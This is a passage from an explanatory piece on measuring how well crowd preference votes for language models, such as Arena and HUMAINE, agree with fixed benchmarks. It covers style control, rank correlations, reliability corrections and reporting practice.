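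With a recruited sample, researchers can correct for this. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 models by 23,404 people in the US and UK. The participants came from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant picked a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then compared the models on four qualities and overall. A session typically took 15 minutes and participants earned £9 an hour, so one comparison cost about £2.25 in pay. All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruited voters are better.

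Their analysis gives each model a general score plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. An adjustment stays near zero unless the votes clearly support a larger one. The published score averages the adjustments, weighted by each group's share of the census population. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It ranked 13th on HELM, a collection of fixed tests, though one model's rank is weak evidence of how far the two kinds of ranking agree.

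Age made the most difference. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or older. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Some of this movement must be noise, since Petrova and colleagues could not reliably separate many of the lower-ranked models. But the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons, so noise should have moved ranks about equally for age, ethnicity and politics, and most of the extra movement between age groups is probably real.

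Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes. People who sign up for paid online studies may be more used to computers than others of the same age, ethnicity and politics. Even so, a few thousand recruited votes are probably more useful for measuring what the general public prefers than a much larger number from an unknown crowd, because more votes reduce random error but not bias from who chose to vote.

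Experts are worth their higher cost when a wrong answer can easily look right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and LLM judges compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were merely too short or ungrammatical. But experts may not share users' tastes. A pharmacist can judge whether advice about a medicine is correct, but patients can better judge whether they understood it. It makes sense to have experts check accuracy and users vote on preference.

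Arena's Expert leaderboard, added in November 2025, uses votes on the 5.5% of prompts that show the most specialised reasoning. The voters are still the people who wrote those prompts, whatever their qualifications.

### One overall choice or several questions

A single overall vote doesn't record why someone preferred an answer. In HUMAINE, Grok 3 came second on reasoning and task performance but eighth on communication style. A buyer who wants a model for data analysis would care mostly about the first result, but an overall vote would combine it with the second.

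Separate questions can be hard to answer, though. In HUMAINE, 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety were ties, against only 10% of overall comparisons. An evaluator would therefore need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to get as many decided votes on trust as on overall preference. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom bring these qualities out. Someone using a model to plan a dinner, for example, won't find out whether it gives reckless medical advice. To measure trust, an evaluator should probably supply prompts where it matters.

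People also struggle to judge one quality of an answer separately from the others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd workers to rate answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark ten kinds of error, across 900 answers in all. They planted some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These were irrelevant but no less true than the model's other answers. They told workers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt, but the workers still marked the planted answers as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of an answer, which then affects every later judgement.

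A question labelled "accuracy" may therefore partly measure how much the voter liked the answer. Asking voters whether a specific claim is true, and giving them a source to check it against, should work better.

### What sways a vote

In the same 2023 study, refusing a reasonable request lowered people's overall ratings more than any other error. Factual errors and changes to information given in the prompt had much less effect.

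Hosking and colleagues then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, without showing these instructions to the crowd workers who rated the answers. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowd workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality ratings was 0.68.

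The models in that study, such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, are long obsolete, and the researchers who did the checking knew what they were looking for. But later studies of real votes show much the same tastes. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly Arena's votes go with various traits, on a scale where 0 means no relation:

| Trait of the answer | Strength |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
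| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Voters rewarded accuracy, but less than length or formatting. On Scale AI's Showdown, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses about 137,000 decided French-language votes on 116 models from compar:IA. Bold text and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently linked with winning, and many of the other effects overlapped.

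Voters may have good reasons to prefer long or formatted answers, since a longer answer may contain more of what the person needed and a table may be easier to read. Measurable style explains only a modest part of individual judgements. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they value with what they reward, the identity of the model and the position of its answer explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all the measured features of the text raised this to 25.6%. But a ranking averages thousands of votes, so a small, steady preference for long answers can move a model several places when scores are close.

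### How Arena adjusts for style

In August 2024 Arena introduced style control, which estimates how models would rank if their answers were equally long and equally formatted. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method. It builds on the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, a logistic regression that predicts each vote from which two models were competing. Style control adds four predictors: the differences between the two answers in length and in their numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. For length, the predictor is

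z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Dividing by the total length makes the difference proportional. Between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, z is 0.33. Between answers of 520 and 500 tokens the gap is also 20, but z is only 0.02. LMSYS then rescales the four predictors so that their effects are comparable, and the predicted chance that A wins becomes

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄)))

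Here a and b are the models' scores, and each g is the weight of one style difference. The regression estimates all the scores and weights together. They can be separated because the same model writes the longer answer in some contests and the shorter one in others. If models tend to win more when their answers are longer, that part of their success is counted in the weight for length. The adjusted ranking uses only the model scores.

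Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If two models have equal scores and one writes an answer that is longer by one unit on the rescaled measure, which would usually mean one standard deviation, the longer answer should win 1/(1 + e^(−0.249)), or 56%, of the votes. That advantage equals about 43 points on Arena's scale.

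The table shows how some of the models of 2024 moved on the overall leaderboard.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell well below most of the leading ones, which matched many users' experience better. Claude 3 Opus gained far more from the adjustment for formatting than from the adjustment for length. The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate, though, because long answers tend to contain more lists. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111.

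Style control can remove only the effects of the traits it measures. Arena later added two traits to its controls: the number of emoji and the answer's emotional tone, which a Gemini model labelled. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 rose. Neither version controls for assertiveness, the trait that misled Hosking's crowd workers.

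Adjusting for style can also remove too much. A worked solution to a reasoning problem is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right, so the regression may count some of a model's ability as style. Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, because voters favoured answers that took longer to appear, perhaps taking the wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason at length are slower, and their answers did better on difficult prompts. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh, and some of that drop may come from penalising the model for reasoning at length.

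Length also gets the same weight whatever the conversation is about. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes differently on its search leaderboard and went back to the ordinary fit there.

LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. An evaluator could run a small one by having a model write the same content at two lengths and asking people to vote between the two versions. Without such a trial, publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings seems best. If a model ranks much lower after the adjustment for style, someone should read its answers, since the drop alone doesn't prove that they are bad.

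### Whether one ranking fits everyone

Style control still produces one ranking for all voters. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, argue that such a ranking misleads most people. From early Arena data on 20 models, they selected the 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes and computed a separate ranking for each. They then compared each person's ranking with the overall one, counting only models that the person had voted on. The average Spearman correlation was 0.043, or almost nothing, with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.432 with Elo ratings.

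Much of this gap between individuals and the crowd could be noise. These people entered 59 different prompts on average. If that meant 59 votes, each of the 20 models appeared about six times, and a win rate based on six contests has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Suppose the models' true win rates range from about 25% to 75%, which gives them a standard deviation of about 15 points. Someone who shared the crowd's preferences exactly would then have a measured ranking that correlated with the crowd's at only about

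15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

For a person with 25 votes, the figure would be about 0.43. These are rough estimates, since they treat rank correlations as ordinary ones and ignore luck in which opponents a model met. Still, dividing the Elo result of 0.432 by 0.6 suggests that people's real preferences correlate with the overall ranking at about 0.7. That leaves room for real differences between people, but most would still broadly agree with the crowd.

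The Bradley–Terry result is far below even this noisy ceiling, although it comes from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste, while Elo smooths each person's ranking towards the aggregate. The explanation for Elo can't be right, because a person's Elo ratings start at 1,000 for every model and use nobody else's votes. Smoothing can pull those ratings closer together, but not towards the aggregate ranking. The agreement measured with Elo must already have been in the votes.

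A more likely explanation is that the Bradley–Terry fit is unreliable with so little data. A model that has won its only contest has no best-fitting score, because a higher score always makes that win more probable. The score it gets depends largely on the software. Elo avoids this problem because one vote can move a rating by at most 32 points. The figure of 0.043 therefore reflects the difficulty of fitting 20 scores to a few dozen votes more than it reflects human taste.

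Gârbacea and colleagues also trained a model to predict people's rankings from the topics and style of their prompts. It had 35% less error than predicting the average Elo ranking. But they tested it on only 18 people and chose its settings by how well they worked on those same 18, so the 35% figure probably overstates the improvement. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than the crowd's ranking does.

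Large groups give stronger evidence than individuals, but that evidence needs the same scrutiny. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) divided about 89,000 Arena votes by language and task. They report that at least two-thirds of decided votes cancel out, meaning that each of these votes for A over B is matched by one for B over A. Closely matched models can produce this result even without deep disagreement among voters. If every voter has the same 60% chance of preferring A, about 80% of the votes will cancel.

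They also found that rankings fitted to one language or language family spread the models much further apart than the global ranking did, and predicted that group's votes better. But the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes on up to 52 models, and it tested predictions on the same votes used to fit the rankings. Under those conditions, a small group's ranking will show wide gaps between models and predict the group's votes well even if its members vote at random. Language may well matter, since models differ in how well they write Arabic or French, but showing this requires testing the rankings on votes that weren't used to fit them.

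Even when groups differ, a single ranking can serve them well or badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, a to f. If 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse, Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top. Someone in the minority who tries the top three gets their three least favourite models.

They propose a standard called local stability. For a list of the top k models, no more than 1/k of people should prefer any one model left off the list to every model on it. The example fails at k = 3 because 40% of people prefer f to all of a, b and c, which exceeds the 33% limit. A fairer list would include f.

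Haghtalab and colleagues also construct a second population that produces the same results for every pair of models, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c. Pooled votes can't distinguish the two populations. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to collect several votes from each person and record, under an anonymous label, which votes belong together. This need puts sites without accounts, such as compar:IA, at a real disadvantage.

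Haghtalab and colleagues simulated voters from Arena data on 20 leading models to see whether the problem might arise in practice. Each simulated person's preferences clustered around the ranking for one of 20 types of prompt. When people within a cluster were very alike, Bradley–Terry rankings failed the standard at the top four and top five. They failed only at the top five when people varied more, and passed at every cutoff when people varied a great deal. Their new method passed in every case. The simulation assumes that each person sticks to one type of request, whereas a real person may ask for both code and recipes. It shows that a leaderboard could shut out a sizeable group, but not that Arena's does.

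For most evaluators, publishing separate rankings for a few groups chosen in advance, such as age bands or languages, with thousands of votes in each, is more practical than publishing personal rankings, which are mostly noise when based on a few dozen votes.

### Choosing the prompts

Letting voters write their own prompts keeps the questions fresh and means voters know what they wanted. Arena's video leaderboard, for example, has counted only votes from the prompt's author since it moved off the chat service Discord, where others could vote too. But the evaluator then doesn't control the mix of tasks. In HUMAINE, 71.5% of conversations were requests for information and 2.4% asked for technical help. On Showdown, 12.4% of prompts involved coding. Coding ability would therefore have more chance to affect the ranking on Showdown, even with identical voters.

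An organisation that already has users can instead draw a random sample of their real requests, remove personal details and near-duplicates, and show voters the models' answers. Every model then gets the same prompts, which reduces noise, and the prompts match the intended use. But voters are judging answers to questions they didn't ask, so they need enough context to recognise a good answer. If the only option is to let voters write their own prompts, the evaluator can sort the prompts by task and weight the votes to match the expected mix of tasks.

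### Choosing the fixed tests

The same mix of tasks should guide the choice of fixed tests, but many tests that appear to cover different things rank models alike. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, calculated Spearman correlations between every pair in a set of about 15 benchmarks. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (Epoch AI reverses these two figures in one passage, but its conclusion fits only this order.)

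Adding a third maths test to two existing ones is therefore unlikely to reveal much. However, 0.73 probably overstates how similarly the tests rank current models. Epoch AI warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test. If two tests both ranked five models from 2026 above five from 2020, but their orderings within each group were unrelated, the expected Spearman correlation would still be 0.76.

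Some of Epoch AI's pairs of tests also had only five models in common. An evaluator should recalculate the correlations using more than five models like the ones under consideration. If two tests still order those models almost identically, the evaluator can drop one. A low correlation alone isn't a reason to keep a test, because a very noisy test correlates poorly with everything. Desai and colleagues found that a test in a different format may add more than one with a different subject in its title.

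Removing duplicates doesn't make the remaining questions resemble real use. In 2024, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, tried to achieve this without writing any new questions. They started by collecting questions that people had typed on the web:

1. A language model, Vicuna 33B, searched part of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and picked out about 20,000 possible user questions.
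2. GPT-4 labelled which of these were genuine, and the team used the labels to train Vicuna further.
3. The trained Vicuna found about two million questions in the whole archive, and GPT-4 Turbo filtered out mistakes and anything that required images or other media.
4. A program matched each web question to the most similar item in a pool of 18 existing benchmarks, including MMLU, by comparing numerical representations of their meaning.

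A web question about the causes of a war might be matched to an existing history item on the same war. Subjects that people often ask about therefore got more items, while benchmarks on narrow subjects contributed fewer. The matched items, with their original answer keys, made up a test of 4,000 questions, and a harder version had 1,000.

Running MixEval cost about 6% as much as running MMLU. Ni and colleagues estimated that ranking one model on Arena would cost $2,936 if each vote cost five cents. MixEval's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Arena's, and its harder version reached 0.96, the highest of any benchmark in the comparison. Ten of 13 general benchmarks had correlations with Arena above 0.5, but only one of eight specialised ones did.

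These correlations are high, but they don't show that the test worked because it matched web questions. MixEval agreed closely with Arena votes even though Ni and colleagues found that Arena's prompts were noticeably more technical than web questions. A broad mix of items that measured general ability might have done nearly as well, particularly if the models varied widely in strength.

The method also matches subjects better than tasks. It may match a request for help writing a complaint to a landlord with a multiple-choice question about leases, because the pool has no item that tests letter writing. The team could refresh the test with new web questions, changing about 85% of the items each time, but the replacements came from the same published benchmarks, so refreshing gave limited protection against models that had seen the answers in training. Several of those benchmarks, including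 MATH, have also become too easy since 2024.

Arena has since moved towards selecting from real requests instead of approximating them with old test items. Besides the Expert leaderboard, it added rankings for eight occupational fields in November 2025, including law, medicine and software, and one based on PDF files that users upload in March 2026. These rankings use people's real tasks, but they depend on votes, so the voters are still self-selected and style can still influence the results. An evaluator who needs an answer key can borrow MixEval's idea by using their own users' requests to decide how many items each subject gets, then writing new items where no existing benchmark has a good match.

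## Measuring agreement between votes and tests

Once an evaluator has votes and test scores for the same models, measuring how closely they agree takes a few lines of code. But the result depends so much on the choice of models, tests and statistics that two honest teams can reach opposite conclusions about the same leaderboard. A careful agreement test goes like this:

1. List the models that have both a vote score and a test score. Make sure both scores come from the same version of each model, at the same reasoning setting.
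2. Write down what will count as agreement before calculating anything.
3. Order the models by each measure and calculate a rank correlation, either Kendall's tau or Spearman's rho.
4. Repeat the calculation for smaller groups of similar models, especially the leaders.
5. Estimate how far noise has lowered the correlation and how far general progress in AI has raised it.

In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied how agreement tests go wrong by running them on pairs of benchmarks from a set of more than 40, including Arena. Their data end in January 2024, so the models are obsolete, but the pitfalls come from the testing method.

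### Which models to include

Kendall's tau between the Arena and MT-Bench rankings ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on which models Perlitz and colleagues included. At 0.65, the two rankings order about one pair of models in six differently, and at 0.99 they order almost every pair the same way.

Part of this is chance. With only five or six models, the standard deviation of tau across random selections was nearly 0.25. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend choosing at least ten models, and preferably more, at random from the whole range available.

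Even ten models is a small sample for estimating tau. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) compared models' average scores on nine benchmarks for AI agents with their scores on other agent benchmarks. In one comparison with seven models, tau was 0.43, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.84, so the result could reflect anything from mild disagreement to close agreement. With 20 models, tau was 0.57 and the interval ran from 0.31 to 0.75.

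Agreement depends as much on how widely the models vary in quality as on how many are compared. When Perlitz and colleagues picked models that were neighbours in the ranking, agreement was lower than for the same number of models picked at random, especially for small groups. Average tau was just under 0.5 among the weakest models, below 0.2 in the middle and around 0.3 at the top, and benchmarks almost never agreed on the top three models.

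This would happen even with perfect measurements. Differences in test scores have one part that follows the votes and another that doesn't. Choosing models with similar vote scores shrinks the first part but leaves the second as it was. If r is the correlation (on the scores themselves) across a wide range of models, and u is the spread of vote scores in the narrow group divided by the spread in the wide one, the expected correlation in the narrow group is

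r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, the formula gives 0.53. This is only a guide, because the formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter. But it shows how a test can correlate at 0.9 with human preference and still be little help in choosing between the five best models.

Both figures are valid, but the wide comparison shows whether a test can separate strong models from weak ones, while the narrow one shows whether it can separate models of similar strength. Perlitz and colleagues recommend reporting both, for example by averaging tau over groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

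### Which correlation, and how high is high

Researchers also measure agreement with different statistics. Pearson's correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, was about 0.2 higher than Kendall's tau for the same benchmarks and models. The line that Perlitz and colleagues fitted predicts a Pearson correlation of about 0.81 when tau is 0.7. With a threshold of 0.8, a benchmark with those values would count as agreeing under Pearson's correlation but not under tau.

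Spearman's rho also tends to be higher than tau. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced ArenaHard, gives both for the same 20 models. Against Arena, MT-Bench had a rho of 0.91 and a tau of 0.78, while a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length had a rho of 0.88 and a tau of 0.71. Correlations from different papers can be compared directly only if they are the same kind.

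Instead of a fixed cut-off, Perlitz and colleagues recommend comparing a test's correlation with those of other tests. They count it as agreeing if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average. Their own figures can show how this works, with Arena as the reference and 20 randomly chosen models:

| Benchmark | Tau with Arena |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.87 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.82 |
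| MMLU | 0.76 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.72 |
| AGIEval | 0.66 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.36 |

The tests' average agreement with the votes is 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Setting the cut-off one standard deviation below the average puts it at 0.52, and only the Open LLM Leaderboard fails. This is fairer than an arbitrary 0.8, but it only compares the tests with each other, so most would still pass even if they all agreed badly with the votes. An evaluator who plans to replace votes with a test also needs an absolute standard, such as how often the test would lead them to pick the wrong model.

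### Which tests to compare with the votes

The same table shows that measured agreement depends heavily on the choice of test. Arena agreed strongly with MT-Bench but weakly with the Open LLM Leaderboard, even though MMLU was one of the tests in that leaderboard.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend combining all the suitable benchmarks into one reference. For each benchmark, they calculate the share of other models that each model beats. They then average these shares across benchmarks, which reduces the influence of any one odd test. For example, in a group of five, a model that comes first on one test and third on another beats all four rivals on the first test and two of them on the second, so its average is 0.75.

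To compare votes with tests, the evaluator should leave the votes out of the combined reference. Otherwise the votes are partly compared with themselves. It is also better to combine tests that have an answer key separately from tests scored by an LLM judge. The two benchmarks closest to Arena in the table both use judges meant to imitate human preference, so a single average would hide whether people's votes agree with measured correctness.

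To see how much these recommendations help, Perlitz and colleagues repeated agreement tests with different choices and measured how much the resulting correlations varied.

| Method | Standard deviation of results |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary choices | 0.31 |
| Combined reference only | 0.23 |
| Recommended choice of statistic and cut-off only | 0.23 |
| More models, chosen at random, only | 0.20 |
| All of these | 0.10 |

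With a standard deviation of 0.31, two teams' results would typically differ by about 0.35. If both teams follow all the advice, the typical difference falls to about 0.11 with no extra testing. However, the results become more consistent partly because choosing models at random from the whole range makes the question easier, since almost any two measures agree that a leading model beats a very weak one. Separate figures for neighbouring models are still necessary because the results no longer depend on close calls.

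### Correcting for noise

Perlitz and colleagues took benchmark scores as given, but noted that an unreliable benchmark can't agree closely with any other ranking. If a benchmark can't rank its top three models consistently, another ranking will match their order only by luck.

There is a standard formula for this, which *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses in a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers:

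observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of votes × reliability of test)

Reliability here is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between models. If votes have a reliability of 0.9 and a test has 0.8, a true correlation of 1 will be measured as √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. A measured correlation of 0.70 then implies a true one of about 0.82.

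An evaluator can estimate both reliabilities by splitting the data:

1. Divide the voters at random into two halves, fit Bradley–Terry scores in each half, and correlate the two sets of scores across models.
2. Repeat with many random splits and average the correlations. Suppose the average is 0.82.
3. Correct for the fact that each half has only half the votes. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), turns 0.82 into 0.90.
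4. Do the same with the test, splitting its items instead of voters. An average of 0.67 between halves becomes 0.80.

All of a person's votes should go in the same half. If one enthusiast's votes end up in both halves, their personal taste will look like a real difference between models. For the same reason, test questions about the same passage should stay together. A site without user accounts can't properly split votes by person, so its reliability estimate will probably be too high.

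*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies the method to human survey answers, using 1,000 random splits, and warns that both formulas are only approximate for rank correlations. With few models, the corrected figure can exceed 1, so it is best reported alongside the raw figure. The study also calculates a quantity related to respondents' ideology for each survey question. Across the questions, the two halves of the respondents correlated at only 0.35 on this quantity, while an AI model's predictions correlated at 0.47 with a half. This is possible because the predictions contain no sampling noise. A precise test could likewise agree with half the voters better than the other half does.

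Published margins of error are enough for a rough estimate of reliability. The top ten scores on Arena's text board in late November 2026 had a variance of about 77. Their margins of error imply that about 10 of this was noise, so the reliability of the order was about 67/77, or 0.87. But most of the real variation came from the few models at the top. From fifth place to tenth, the variance was about 5, less than the roughly 7 expected from noise alone. The estimated reliability there is zero, so if a test ranks these six models differently, that isn't evidence that it disagrees with voters.

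As data is added, the order of two models settles quickly if they are far apart and slowly if they are nearly tied. A derivation in *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning on tables, shows that the expected disagreement between two independent benchmarks of the same kind shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate set by the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how fragile a near-tie can be. Huang and colleagues searched 57,477 Arena votes for the most influential ones and found that deleting two put a different model in first place. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Random deletions would rarely change the leader, so the result mainly shows that the top two models were almost level. In MT-Bench's human votes, changing the leader took 92 deletions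 out of 3,355. Huang and colleagues attribute this to MT-Bench's expert voters and carefully designed questions, but it also had only six models.

Splitting a benchmark's items into halves measures only the noise that comes from the choice of items. Agent benchmarks also run each model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Hardy and colleagues found that nine such benchmarks ranked combinations of model and scaffold with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the underlying models with reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84, because some models did better with one scaffold and some with another. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153. If the same scaffold ran all the tasks, its effects would be present in both halves, and the test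 would look far more reliable than it is. When a test like this disagrees with votes, evaluators should try a second scaffold before concluding that the votes and the test reflect different qualities.

### Agreement that comes from general progress

Although noise reduces the measured agreement between votes and tests, the steady improvement of AI models inflates it. Newer and larger models tend to do better on everything, so votes and tests can rank models from different years similarly even if they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single general component accounts for about half the variation in scores across its collection of benchmarks.

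In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 recent model configurations on 12 tests, from academic questions to customer service. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Release date explained about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7.

To remove the effect of date, an evaluator can fit a line that predicts each model's vote score from its release date, and keep the difference between the actual and predicted scores. After doing the same for the test scores, they correlate the two sets of differences. If votes and test correlate with each other at r, and with release date at a and b, the result is

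(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

When a = b = 0.7, a correlation of r = 0.8 falls to 0.61, so much of the agreement remains. A correlation of r = 0.5 falls to 0.02, so release dates explain nearly all of the agreement.

The same method works for model size when developers publish it. Zhu cites Kearns's study of the Open LLM Leaderboard, in which removing the predicted effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Most leading developers don't disclose model size, so release date is usually the only option.

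Adjusting for date has drawbacks. In Zhu's data, it lowered the main factor's share of the variation that the tests had in common from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the confidence interval for the fall ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so there may have been no real fall. The fall was 24 points when each model had one entry instead of a separate entry for each reasoning setting. The adjustment also removes real improvement. Votes and tests may both rank a 2026 model above a 2024 one because it is better, which matters to someone deciding whether to upgrade but not to a buyer choosing between current models.

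For that buyer, Zhu suggests the simpler method of comparing only models released at about the same time. The evaluator might use models from the past six months, or split a longer list at its middle release date and calculate the correlation in each half. Desai and colleagues used such a split to check whether old, weak models were driving their results, and eight of their nine findings held in both halves.

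A short window leaves fewer models with more similar scores, so chance and narrow range become problems again. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI prices and quality, found that among models of similar ability, accuracy on one benchmark had a correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability. The study treats the correlation between any two benchmarks with fewer than 20 models in common as inconclusive. Its one negative correlation, between the old maths test GSM8K and a newer one, was based on 11 models. Low agreement among models released within the same six months is therefore worth taking seriously only if it remains after correcting for noise.

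An easy extra check is whether the test agrees with the votes better than simply ordering the models by price or release date does. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models predict the effects of changes in a company, makes a similar check on its own ranking. Ordering models by price put 67% of pairs in the same order as their success at predicting real changes. If a test agrees with the votes no better than price or release date does, it adds little information about what voters like.

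### Tests tuned to match votes

A high correlation with Arena is also weak evidence if a test's makers used Arena to design the test. Suppose a team tries 30 versions of a test and keeps the one that best matches Arena's ranking of 20 models. Some of that match will be luck, just as the score of a developer's best variant is partly luck. Fitting weights to combine test scores is even riskier, because with seven models and seven freely chosen weights, one can usually reproduce any set of human ratings exactly, even from irrelevant scores.

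Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, had people hold 10-minute conversations with seven voice assistants and collected 776 ratings. Scores on a set of about 16,000 audio test items correlated with the ratings at 0.85. After they fitted weights to a small selection of items, the correlation rose to 0.98. They rightly tested the weights on models left out of the fitting, but they had selected the items using benchmark results from 18 models, including all seven voice assistants, so the held-out models still influenced the selection. This problem is fairly mild because the selection didn't use the human ratings. A larger concern is that seven models are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.98 from a somewhat lower one.

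In mid-2024, several teams each reported that their own new test matched Arena best. MixEval's harder version had a correlation of 0.96 with Arena. ArenaHard, made from Arena prompts, reached 0.95 on 20 leading models. *Auto-Arena* (2024), in which models question each other and a panel of LLM judges decides the winner, reports 0.92 on nine models. These claims can all be true because each team used different models and a different version of Arena's ranking.

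Correlations often fall when someone else recalculates them. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) cites a correlation of 0.98 between the length-adjusted AlpacaEval and Arena, as reported by AlpacaEval's makers. The correlation was 0.88 in the ArenaHard comparison and 0.82 in Auto-Arena's. These falls suggest a tuned test failing on new models but don't prove it. ArenaHard's makers used only leading models, and a narrow range alone lowers correlations. From their comparison to Auto-Arena's, the correlation with Arena fell by 0.08 for MT-Bench, 0.09 for ArenaHard and 0.06 for AlpacaEval. A general cause, such as the smaller set of models, would explain such similar falls better than tuning would.

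To test for tuning, the makers should freeze the items, weights and judge, then calculate the correlation on models released later. Holding out a random fifth of the existing models is a weaker test, because a held-out model is often closely related to one used for tuning. When there are too few new releases, leaving out all of one developer's models at a time is a reasonable substitute. In either case, the test models should cover a similar range of quality to the models used for tuning. Otherwise, a fall in the correlation could come from either tuning or the difference in range.

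### What to report

*RehearsalBench* is a useful example of reporting. It compares how 12 models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked at predicting real changes, against criteria set in advance. Someone comparing votes with tests should publish at least the following:

- **Number of models.** Count different models, not reasoning settings of the same one. Below ten, the correlation is little more than a hint, and 20 or more is much better.
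- **Range of quality.** Give the highest and lowest scores and the release dates, with a separate correlation for models of similar age.
- **Confidence interval.** Redraw the voters and the test items at random, refit both rankings each time, and see how much the correlation varies. RehearsalBench's interval leaves out uncertainty in the benchmark scores, so it is too narrow. It is also worth dropping parts of the data. RehearsalBench's rho was 0.92, but without two cases about US banks it was 0.73.
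- **Agreement among the top five.** State how many models appear in both top fives and whether the same one comes first. RehearsalBench's two rankings had the same top five, whereas two unrelated rankings of 12 models would share about two on average. Even so, one model fell from second to fifth, because several scores were nearly equal.
- **Share of pairs ordered differently.** This is easier to understand than a correlation, and equals (1 − tau)/2 when there are no ties. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that two tests of making software faster disagreed on 9 of 28 pairs, or 32%. Scoring both by one test's rule lowered this to 6 pairs, but scoring both by the other's raised it to 11. The evaluator should also give the share among pairs whose scores differ by more than the noise, since near-ties will often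 swap places for no reason.

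## What the agreement studies found

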